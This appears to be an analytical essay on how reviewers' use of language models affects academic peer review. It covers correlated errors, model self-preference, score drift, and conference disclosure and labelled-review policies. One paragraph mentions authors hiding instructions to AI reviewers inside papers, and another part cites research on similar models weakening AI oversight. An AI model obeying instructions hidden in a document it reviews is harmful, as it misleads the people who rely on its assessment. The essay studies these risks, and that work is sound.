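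Pangram's results were not much better where people had asked for the ban. It rated 59.0% of reviews human-written when the reviewers had chosen the ban themselves, and 50.6% when the papers' authors had demanded it.

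## 2024 to 2026: what a check loses when the checker consults a similar model

A conference collects several reviews of each paper because one reader may notice what another misses. Suppose that three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time, and that their misses are unrelated. All three miss it in

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or 6.4% of cases. Now suppose that all three copy their criticisms from the same model, which misses the flaw 30% of the time. Each review is better than before, but all three now miss the same flaws, so the panel misses 30% of them, nearly five times as many.

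This loss doesn't show in any single review. ICML's area chairs rated reviews one at a time, and the researchers who ran its experiment compared average scores and acceptance rates, so three good but identical reviews would have passed both checks.

### When copying one model still helps

If each of *n* reviewers independently misses a flaw with probability *r*, the panel misses it with probability rⁿ. Copying a model that misses the flaw with probability *m* therefore helps only if

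m < rⁿ

For three reviewers who each miss 40%, the model would have to miss fewer than 6.4%, and for four, fewer than 2.6%.

Real reviewers aren't fully independent, because some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of the flaws and 70% of the harder half. Each still misses 40% on average, but the share that all three miss is now (0.1³ + 0.7³) / 2, or about 17%. In general, to catch more flaws than the panel it replaces, the model must have a miss rate lower than the share of flaws that everyone on that panel would miss.

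Reviewers also miss far more than 40% of errors in controlled trials, where they found only a quarter to a third of those that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). Three such reviewers working independently would together miss 30–42% of the errors, so a model that missed 30% would do at least as well as all three. Some researchers think models already do better than that. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that machine reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they tried. Copying a model therefore doesn't always make reviewing worse, but a second copy of the same review adds nothing, however good the review is.

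The calculation also leaves out mistaken objections. If three reviewers each independently raise a mistaken objection to 10% of papers, all three will raise the same one on fewer than one paper in a thousand. If they all copy one model with that error rate, they will do so on one paper in ten, and the area chair will see a consensus.

### One copier is different from three

Covert use is usually mixed, with some reviewers copying a model and others reading the paper themselves. In the original example, the panel's miss rate depends on how many of the three reviewers copy:

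| Reviewers who copy the model | Calculation | Flaws that the panel misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4³ | 6.4% |
| One | 0.3 × 0.4² | 4.8% |
| Two | 0.3 × 0.4 | 12% |
| Three | 0.3 | 30% |

The first copier improves the panel if the model's misses are unrelated to the human ones. The second weakens it, because the panel loses another human reader without gaining a new one. In general, *k* copiers leave the panel better off only if *m* is below rᵏ.

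Pangram classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully machine-written. If each of three reviewers copied the same model with that probability, the panel would miss 6.6% of the flaws, almost the same as with no copying. If the probability were 50%, it would miss about 11%. In this example, occasional copying does little harm on average, but the loss grows quickly once copying is common.

Reviewers also rarely copy everything and read nothing. Suppose that all three reviewers take every correct criticism from the model and also look for flaws themselves. The panel then misses a flaw only if the model and all three reviewers miss it. If they read as carefully as before, the panel misses 0.3 × 0.4³, or 1.9%, which is better than either people or the model alone. If they skim, and each misses 80% of the flaws, the panel misses 15%. A model can therefore help even if it makes reviewers somewhat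 lazier. The panel still does better than three careful reviewers without a model as long as each reviewer's own miss rate stays just under 60% or lower.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

Reviewers who use different chatbots would lose less, if those chatbots made different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far they do. They started from an older measure called error consistency:

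k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. *k* subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when both models are accurate. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 91%, *k* is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions instead of the 1% expected by chance, so each model shares more than half of its errors with the other.

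The researchers refined this into a measure called CAPA, which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each answer. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

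The models were open ones from a public leaderboard, far weaker than those of late 2026, and they picked answers from a list, which is not much like reviewing a paper. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a test closer to peer review and got a more encouraging result. It planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones different AI reviewing systems caught. The systems had similar overall detection rates but caught noticeably different errors. Correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

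These correlations show how much a second chatbot is worth. If two models each miss a flaw with probability *m*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, both miss it with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each model misses 30% of the flaws (*m* = 30%), two unrelated models would both miss 9% of them, and two copies of one model would both miss 30%. Two models would both miss 13% if the correlation between their errors were 0.2, and 20% if it were 0.54. Two independent reviewers who each missed 40% of the flaws would both miss 16%. So in this example, two reviewers who consult different chatbots do about as well together as two who consult none, even though each misses fewer flaws individually.

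Larger panels of models also add less than their number suggests. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Together, they agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would have. The models also did not mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

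Human reviewers also leave out most of the problems their colleagues raise, so that omission rate is less serious than it sounds. In Gusev's analysis of ICLR 2026, two reviews without signs of machine text shared only about a tenth of the problems they raised. The main measure that Wei and colleagues used also excluded real flaws that the models found but no human had noticed. The comparison with 2.4 to 3 reviewers is more informative, because eight reviewers with independent opinions and ordinary human judgment would have counted as eight.

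When Baumann and colleagues had models review 60 ICLR papers, the models' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another and at 0.15 with human scores. Agreement between models is not itself a flaw, because perfect judges would agree completely. But if the models had agreed mainly because they recognised the qualities that human reviewers reward, their scores should also have matched the human scores more closely. Noise in the human scores explains part of the low correlation.

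### Are real reviews becoming more alike?

The average overlap between ICLR reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round. Gusev measures overlap by dividing the number of problems two reviews share by the number in the shorter review's list.

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems raised per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems raised by three reviews together | 19.9 | 19.0 |
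| New problems added by the third review | 6.12 | 5.46 |
| Problems shared by two reviews, on average | 0.61 | 1.10 |

Individual reviews contained as much criticism as before, but authors got less from having three of them. The loss was moderate, since a third review still identified more than five new problems, about 11% fewer than a year earlier.

Overlap also rose between reviews that Gusev's detector did not flag, from 10.8% to 14.5%. That rise of 3.7 points compares with 9.3 points across all pairs of reviews, so most of the overall increase is associated with flagged reviews. The rise among unflagged reviews could come from people who took criticisms from a model and wrote them up themselves, or it could have nothing to do with models.

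The series covers only two years, and Gusev relied on a language model to find and match the problems. Three other models produced differences in the same direction for every main comparison, but Gusev acknowledges that the models may share errors in this task too. More reassuringly, when Gusev applied the detector to reviews from before ChatGPT, the 45% that looked most machine-like did not overlap noticeably more than the rest. The detector therefore does not simply pick out people who make common criticisms.

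Models' reviews may converge partly because they draw on the same parts of a paper. Gusev cites a study by Ghosh and colleagues in which more than half of the weaknesses that models found came from a paper's appendix. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses from the appendix rose from 11.3% in 2026 to 27.6% in 2027. Models' reviews also repeat the same questions across different papers. In the simulated reviews by Baumann and colleagues, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in ICLR's actual reviews each appeared for fewer than 1% of papers.

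### Do models favour text like their own?

Consulting a model might also bias a reviewer toward papers that a model helped to write. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models rated their own text above other text, a tendency called self-preference.

Goel and colleagues found that language models also give higher marks to other models that make similar mistakes. They had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult exam questions correctly. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's marks and how similar its mistakes were to the judge's was 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the model's accuracy. The correlation was generally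 weaker for larger judges.

This bias can arise simply because a judge without an answer key relies on what it has learned, so it tends to accept answers that contain its own errors. The same could happen in peer review if an author and a reviewer consult similar models. The reviewer's model will probably accept a false claim that the author's model accepted. Goel and colleagues also found that a model learns more from another model's labels when the two are less alike, which gives developers another reason to care where their labels came from.

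Sharma and colleagues studied real reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025, and at first model-assisted reviews seemed to favour papers with more machine text. Papers that showed little sign of model use scored 0.25 points higher in assisted reviews than in human ones, while papers with more machine text scored 0.63 points higher.

But papers with a lot of machine text were weaker on average, and assisted reviews were lenient towards weak papers of every kind. The researchers therefore compared assisted and human reviews of the same paper, for the 10,945 papers that had both:

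| Comparison | Extra points for assisted papers | Extra points for other papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews, allowing for research area | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The remaining difference of 0.10 could be due to chance (p = 0.058). When the researchers grouped papers by the score from another human reviewer, no group showed a significant difference, though this comparison included only 333 assisted papers. A separate regression found some favouritism towards papers of middling quality. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a large bias than against a small one. They also don't show which model an author or reviewer used, so they can't be used to test whether a model favours its own writing.

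The reviews that GPT-4o wrote on its own show how leniency can look like favouritism. Nearly all of them gave a score of 6 or 7. Human reviewers had given an average of 5.12 to papers with little machine text and 4.15 to papers with more. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5, regardless of who or what wrote it, would exceed the human scores by 1.4 points for the first group and 2.35 for the second. GPT-4o exceeded them by 1.6 and 2.2 points. Among accepted papers, which vary less in quality, the difference between the two groups disappeared.

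Such compressed scores do more damage than generous ones. If a reviewer always scores a point too high, an area chair can subtract the point, but if a reviewer gives every paper nearly the same score, the area chair can't use those scores to rank the papers.

### The same paper, scored again

Newer models are not all lenient. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models reviewed 150 papers that each carried a statement that the authors had used no AI. Flash, a Google model, gave an average score of 8.08 and rated 96% of the papers a weak accept or better. Anthropic's Haiku gave an average of 3.95 and rated only 7% that highly. ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions, and none of the six models came close to that rate. The models also agreed little on how to rank the papers, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.15 to 0.66. If a reviewer adopts a chatbot's score,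 the score therefore depends heavily on which chatbot the reviewer uses.

Even a single model can give the same paper different scores from one run to the next. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study published in October 2026. Zongrui Yang and colleagues had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for just over 30%. The article's headline reverses the result, because 56.5% is the share of papers whose score did not drift.

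Depending on the model, the scores for 91.5% to 100% of the papers stayed within one point across all ten runs. Voss seems too harsh in arguing that reviewers fail at something basic if their score for a paper moves from 6 to 7 within a week. Human reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly, and a conference can't test how consistently one person scores a paper, because that person would remember it. But a single point can decide the outcome for a paper near the acceptance threshold.

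How consistently a model judges the same work varies a good deal with the model and the task. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models review ten papers ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores for the same paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' work on open research problems, GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Astra was more consistent partly because it failed every submission on the stricter criteria.

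Averaging several runs reduces noise but doesn't remove the model's consistent biases. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that saw only the abstracts. Averaging five ratings instead of using one improved its ranking of the papers, raising the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48. But with a fixed cut-off score of 6, its agreement on which papers to accept stayed close to zero because its scores fell in the wrong part of the scale. A new version of a model can also bring new biases, so *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues against treating machine scores as stable measurements of a paper's quality.

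Variation between runs can mislead an area chair about how independent two reviews are. If two reviewers put a paper into the same chatbot and get a 6 and a 7 in different words, the reviews will look like the work of two people with slightly different opinions. Suppose that a model misses 30% of flaws. It always misses 20% of all flaws, for example because it can't follow a certain kind of argument, and it misses the other 10% by chance, out of the 80% that it is able to find. In three runs it would miss

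0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

The second and third runs remove nearly all of the chance misses, but the panel still misses a fifth of the flaws. Three people who each missed 40% of the flaws independently would together miss only about 6%.

### Seeing the model's verdict first

The benefit of combining a model with a human reader depends on the reader continuing to look for problems the model didn't mention. The tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues gives an idea of how strongly people follow an answer they see in advance. GPT-4's suggestions raised workers' overlap with its labels from 40% to 81–87%, which means workers accepted between 68% (41 / 60) and 78% (47 / 60) of its labels that they would otherwise have left out.

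Some of those labels were probably correct, and accepting them was sensible. The workers were paid non-experts, so researchers reviewing papers in their own field may be harder to sway. But a tired reviewer reading an unfamiliar paper is in much the same position.

Models are also influenced by what they read first. Newsroom America reports that in the study by Wei and colleagues, models that read one another's reviews moved their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The researchers also asked nine models to accept or reject papers based on the reviews. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of the submissions when they had machine-written reviews, compared with 5.8% when they had the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most of them rejected it when given the human reviews. The comparison favours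 human reviews somewhat, because the conference had based its decisions on them. It still shows that when nine models agree, they can all be repeating the reviews they were given.

One remedy is for people to judge first and consult a model afterwards. ICLR did this in 2025 with an official tool, studied by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), that gave reviewers suggestions once they had written their reviews. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment with the tool on more than 20,000 reviews, in which 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. Schroeder's workers accepted labels at a far higher rate, but comparing the two rates doesn't test the effect of judging first, because the workers received answers to the question itself and the reviewers received comments on a finished text. Revising a review also takes more effort than ticking a box.

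Judging before consulting the model is useful even if people later defer to it, because an area chair could compare the original opinion with the revised one. ICML recommended much the same order to reviewers under its permissive policy but could not check whether they followed it. Its experiment varied only whether reviewers were allowed to use models, so it didn't test the order.

Another possible remedy is to hold people responsible for the result, but there is less evidence about whether this works. ICLR made its 2026 reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, and many still submitted reviews that were mostly machine-written. It is unclear whether the rule made anyone more careful, because there was no comparison group of reviewers without this responsibility.

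### The paper can influence the model

A model reads the submission as part of its input, so both the wording and the content of a paper can affect the review. The crudest way to exploit this is to hide instructions to the model in the paper, which conferences treat as misconduct when authors do it. Ordinary rewriting can also raise scores. When Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers using an earlier machine review, without human oversight, the scores from AI reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points. The researchers attribute the rise to style rather than better science. No conference rule forbids such rewriting, since authors may use models to improve their writing.

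The rewritten papers also became more similar to one another. If machine reviewers reward a particular style, authors have a reason to adopt it, so a field whose reviewers secretly rely on models could drift towards that style without anyone choosing it.

If three reviewers all consult the same chatbot, one persuasive text works on the whole panel, and the author can test drafts on that chatbot as often as they like. Good prose sways human reviewers too, but an author who faces three independent people has to persuade each of them and can't try out the paper on them beforehand.

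Honest authors can weaken the check in a similar way. Suppose that an author asks the model from the earlier example to find flaws before submitting, and fixes everything it reports. The paper improves, since only 30% of the original flaws remain. But two-thirds of those are flaws that the model always misses. When a reviewer later puts the paper into the same model, it will miss

(0.2 + 0.1 × 0.125) / 0.3 ≈ 0.71

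or 71% of the remaining flaws, compared with 30% of the flaws in the first draft. A human reader whose misses are unrelated to the model's would still miss only 40%. The more authors check their papers with a model before submitting, the less a reviewer adds by consulting the same one.

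## Late 2026: disclosure rules and openly labelled machine reviews

Some conferences now arrange that advance check for authors. ICLR offered authors private comments on their 2027 submissions from a tool built on Google's Gemini models (ICLR, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). Reviewers and area chairs do not see the comments. ICML had offered the tool earlier in the year. In a survey about it, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

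Organisers have also started bringing reviewers' use of models into the open instead of banning it. ICLR requires reviewers to keep a record of that use, while other organisers commission machine reviews and label them as such.

### What ICLR 2027 makes reviewers record

ICLR required reviewers to disclose model use in 2026. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires anyone who uses a model to generate or edit any part of a review to submit their own original assessment, written without a model, and their exchanges with the model. Authors never see the original assessment, but senior area chairs and program chairs may see it. The policy suggests skipping the model altogether, because the organisers are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts".

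Organisers can then compare three texts:

| Where a criticism appears | Where it probably came from |
|---|---|
| First assessment and final review | The reviewer |
| Exchanges with the model and final review | The model, or the reviewer's thinking during the conversation |
| Final review only | A later thought, or model use that the reviewer left out |
| First assessment only | The reviewer, who then dropped it, perhaps on the model's advice |

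The exchanges also show whether the reviewer asked for better grammar or for a list of weaknesses. If several reviewers of a paper used models, an area chair with access to their first assessments could see which objections they had raised independently.

None of this works if a model also wrote the first assessment. A reviewer can ask one chatbot for rough notes on a paper, then ask another to polish them. The notes, the exchange and the review would all be consistent. The form also can't show that the notes were written first, since a model can turn a finished review into plausible notes in seconds. ICLR counts a generated first assessment as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's papers, but it first has to discover that a model wrote the assessment.

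ICLR also treats a "substantial" mismatch between the first assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. This could discourage useful changes. If the reviewer missed a real error in a proof and a model points it out, adding it to the review makes the two texts differ. The recorded exchange should explain the difference, but a cautious reviewer might leave the error out or quietly add it to the first assessment.

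ICLR requires reviewers to disclose both polishing and generation, so detectors should work better for its rule than for one that allows polishing and forbids generation. The organisers mainly have to worry about false positives on unaided human writing, which are rare for the best detectors. Detectors would still miss many reviewers who used a model for polishing, since even Pangram classifies most polished reviews as human-written.

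When the 2027 reviews became public in November 2026, authors again complained that chatbots had written some of them. The share can't be estimated from complaints, and Gusev's two detectors flagged 63% and 17% of the reviews, results too far apart to settle it. Outsiders can't work out how many reviewers broke the rule, because the first assessments are private.

A conversation would be harder to fake than a written text. In September 2026 an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) described ten cases in which the journal was about to reject a paper and asked its authors to talk about it. Most of these authors failed to answer questions, some of them basic, about their own submissions. No conference could interview thousands of reviewers, but an area chair could question the few whose records look doubtful.

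### Machine reviews with a label

The pressure to use machine reviews comes largely from the number of papers. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, notes that TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19 days. If reviewing gets noisier as a result, authors have more reason to submit sloppy work and hope to get lucky, which increases submissions further.

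AAAI ran the largest trial of labelled machine reviews. For its 2026 conference, it added one to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five passes covering framing, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

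Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses, each rating a human or machine review on a scale from −2 to 2. Machine reviews did better on six of the nine criteria. Positive numbers in the table favour them:

| Criterion | Difference |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
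| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

These averages probably overstate the machine reviews' advantage. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of machine reviews, and they had more reason to resent the human reviews, which came with scores that could get a paper rejected. Committee members also rated machine reviews higher overall, but by a smaller margin.

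Committee members' other answers suggest that the two kinds of review complement each other. While 46.6% said the machine review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, 49.4% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that machine reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

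Biswas and colleagues also had a language model insert 783 errors into published papers. The full system caught 63.9% of them, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 42.9%. Secretly pasting a paper into a chatbot is closer to using the single prompt, so the conference may get a worse machine review than the full system could have produced for a dollar.

Since July 2026, every TMLR submission has received one machine review that covers only soundness, alongside the usual human reviews. The restriction fits the AAAI results, in which the system caught 76% of the planted correctness errors but only 45% of those involving significance. TMLR calls the scheme experimental and announced it without giving results.

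CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, is using models in its 2027 review process, but not to write reviews. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes three tools, which check whether submissions are complete, match papers to reviewers, and help people decide which papers to reject without review. The organisers left out a fourth tool that would have assessed papers against a rubric. People make every decision that affects a submission, although Cox and colleagues concede that a "human in the loop" is not enough of a safeguard unless everyone knows what that person should do with the machine's output. They plan to report on the tools after the conference in May 2027.

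STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets reviewers use AI. Its program committee describes this policy in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026).

### The case that delegation does little harm

A reviewer who breaks the rules by submitting a machine review may still be helping the authors if it is better than the one a tired expert would have written. King and Worthington provide the best evidence for this view. They used 124 papers that academics had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026, with instructions to read the whole paper and be comprehensive and constructive. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. The machine reviews were therefore compared with much stronger human reviews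 than those at a typical conference.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper with only the anonymised manuscript and the instructions given to the human experts, and separately with a specially written prompt and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the human and machine reviews. It first listed the topics relevant to each paper, so that neither review would lose marks for omitting a topic that didn't apply, such as figures in a paper without any.

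Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, summarises a comparison of paired reviews, one written by a human and one by a model. GPT-5.5 preferred the machine review in every pair. Three former editors of major journals, who did not know that a model had written one review in each pair, chose the machine review in 26 of 30 judgments. The machine reviews made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews and cited no invented sources. Their advantage remained when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length, or rewrote the human reviews in a model's style.

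The editors' choices persuade me more than GPT-5.5's unanimous verdict. Rewriting the human reviews removes GPT-5.5's bias towards machine prose, but not any preference it has for the kinds of criticism that models tend to make. Even 30 independent judgments would leave a wide range of uncertainty, from about 70% to 95%, and these came from only three people. Still, the lower end is well above half.

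A reviewer could also reproduce the simpler of the two conditions by giving a chatbot the paper and the conference's instructions. Secret machine reviews therefore need not be worse than official ones if the reviewer uses a strong model and takes some care.

But the study compared one review with another, so it can't show how machine reviewing affects a panel. King and Worthington say they did not measure the collective effects of switching to machine reviewing, or whether the reviews led authors to improve their papers. The reviews were also meant to help authors revise, not to help an editor decide what to publish. Turner accepts that models may now be better at helping authors but argues that an accountable person should advise the editor.

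### Comparisons that point the other way

Specialists who rated individual criticisms reached a more mixed verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and machine reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, important and backed by enough evidence. On a composite of all three, a reviewing system built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer.

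That result supports King and Worthington, but the same study found that machine reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. Models often misinterpreted a subfield's methods, lost track of long supplementary files or exaggerated small problems. The two studies used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the conflicting findings on errors. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, or specialists may notice mistakes that other judges miss.

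The percentages also favour short reviews. The researchers limited machine reviews to five criticisms per paper, and these averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. If the composite is roughly the share of criticisms that passed all three tests, a GPT-5.2 review contained about two and a half good criticisms (4.2 × 0.60) and a strong human review about four (8.8 × 0.48). An author might prefer the longer review, even with more weak criticisms in it.

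Two smaller comparisons that King and Worthington cite also conflict. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews a model had written. They rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

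Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in leading journals. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, but the rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the best model detected 60.5% of the flaws and the worst 17.0%.

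Hamroun concludes that the models' output is an uneven signal. That seems fair for the recommendations, although a paper published in *Nature* may still need work. The detection rates are less damning, because human reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of planted errors. The best of these models would probably beat a typical reviewer, though the worst would do badly. The comparison is rough because the flaws in those trials were different.

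Other tests found models far too lenient. Verma led a study in which six older OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four models accepted nearly all the papers and two, including GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) compared models' scores for 50 ICLR papers with the average human scores and found a correlation of 0.62 for one model and −0.01 for another.

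The finding that machine reviews beat experts applies to a strong model with good instructions. When a reviewer uses a model secretly, the area chair doesn't know which model it was or what the reviewer asked it to do.

Baumann and colleagues argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that today's systems should not write reviews, even if each one looks good. They say machine reviewing must at least preserve the variety of opinion that several experts provide and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science. The models they tested did neither. They also cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official machine reviews.

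The study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues gives the first objection good support. In it, two machine reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. But the objection applies to panels in which models replace people. Adding one machine review to three human ones removes no human opinion, and about a quarter of the machine criticisms in the study were ones no human reviewer had made. Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend machine reviewers as complements to human ones.

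The second objection is harder to answer, because an author can test drafts on the official model as easily as on any other. King and Worthington suggest that journals publish a review prompt, have authors respond to the machine review before submitting, and give the editor a second review from a private prompt. The private prompt would make it harder to tailor a paper to the review, but it wouldn't help against changes that make the model's review more favourable under any prompt.

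### Why good machine reviews favour open use

As machine reviews improve, the case for obtaining them secretly from reviewers gets weaker. A conference can produce one for every paper in a day, with a model it has tested and instructions it has checked. It can't produce another person's reading of the paper that way, so a reviewer who secretly submits machine text gives the conference a review it could easily have produced itself instead of a human one, which is harder to get.

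An area chair also has to decide how much weight to give an objection that several reviewers share. In the earlier example, a person notices a given flaw 60% of the time and a model notices it 70% of the time. Suppose that each also raises a given mistaken objection 10% of the time, and that an objection is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone reviews the paper. If all three reviews raise it, the odds that it is right are:

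| Who wrote the three reviews | Calculation | Odds that the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | (0.6 / 0.1)³ | 216 to 1 |
| Two people and a model | (0.6 / 0.1)² × (0.7 / 0.1) | 252 to 1 |
| One person and two copies of a model | (0.6 / 0.1) × (0.7 / 0.1) | 42 to 1 |
| Three copies of a model | 0.7 / 0.1 | 7 to 1 |

An area chair who knows which row applies can weigh the objection correctly. One who knows only that each reviewer has a 21% chance of having copied the model must use average odds of about 90 to 1, which are too low when three people read the paper and much too high when none did. The model is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes only from the label.

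Openness also makes mistakes easier to correct. If an official model turns out to misread a certain kind of proof, the organisers can find every affected paper. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on ICML's rejections, similarly argues that peer review breaks down when covert use prevents anyone from tracing who made a judgment.

However, labelling the official review doesn't reveal whether models also wrote the reviews that appear under human names. Verma points out that the AAAI trial did not examine whether the human reviewers used models too. If two of them did, the area chair may have seen three machine opinions, with only one labelled. An official review might also make covert use easier by giving reviewers something to copy. But organisers can compare the human reviews with it. A human review that repeats most of the official review's criticisms adds little, whoever wrote it, and an area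 chair can see that without a detector.

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests that giving the official machine review to only one reviewer may combine machine help with independent reading better than giving it to everyone. An editor could also withhold it until all the human reviews are in. Neither arrangement protects independence if reviewers who haven't seen it consult a chatbot anyway.

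### Crowding out, and who pays for a rule

Quick machine reviews can displace human ones when nobody can tell them apart, an argument associated with the economist Alex Imas. Suppose a careful review takes five hours and a machine-written one takes 20 minutes. A conscientious reviewer with five papers spends 25 hours on them, while one who secretly uses a model spends less than two. If area chairs give both the same credit, the careful reviewer gets nothing for the extra 23 hours and may eventually stop reviewing or start using a model.

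Economists know this pattern from markets in which buyers can't judge quality, so sellers of good products drop out. King and Worthington's results suggest that peer review differs from these markets, because a machine-written review may look better than a human one. Area chairs who reward the best-looking review could then speed up the loss of human reviewers. Human reviews add independence, which a chair can't see in a single review.

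The mechanism is plausible, but there is little direct evidence that it has driven careful reviewers away. In *What to do about AI referee reports*, Gans guesses that models substantially or entirely wrote about half of the journal reviews of Gans's own papers. The signs included fussy complaints about formatting and demands for proofs that were already in the appendix. Careless people make the same mistakes, and one economist's papers are a small sample. Reviewers also don't respond only to incentives, since many ICML reviewers avoided models because of the rules.

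Crowding out gives organisers a reason to keep human and machine reviews distinguishable, but it doesn't follow that they should ban models. The usual objection to a ban is that a rule nobody can enforce penalises only honest people. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of the surveyed ICML reviewers under the ban had used a model anyway, and that 36.5% of those under the permissive rule had gone beyond what it allowed. Reviewers who complied gave up the time savings or help with their English, while most of those who broke the rules kept these benefits and went unpunished.

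This reply carries weight against bans, but it also applies to disclosure. An honest ICLR reviewer who wants help with grammar has to submit the original text and the exchange with the model, and may be questioned about any differences, while a dishonest one can deny using a model and submit nothing extra. Disclosure is less of a burden on honest reviewers than a ban, since they may still use the tool, but they will mostly report harmless uses unless it is safe to admit to heavier ones. An organiser who wants to count independent opinions could therefore accept an admission that a review is largely machine-written, give that review less weight, find another reader, and penalise only those who lie about it.
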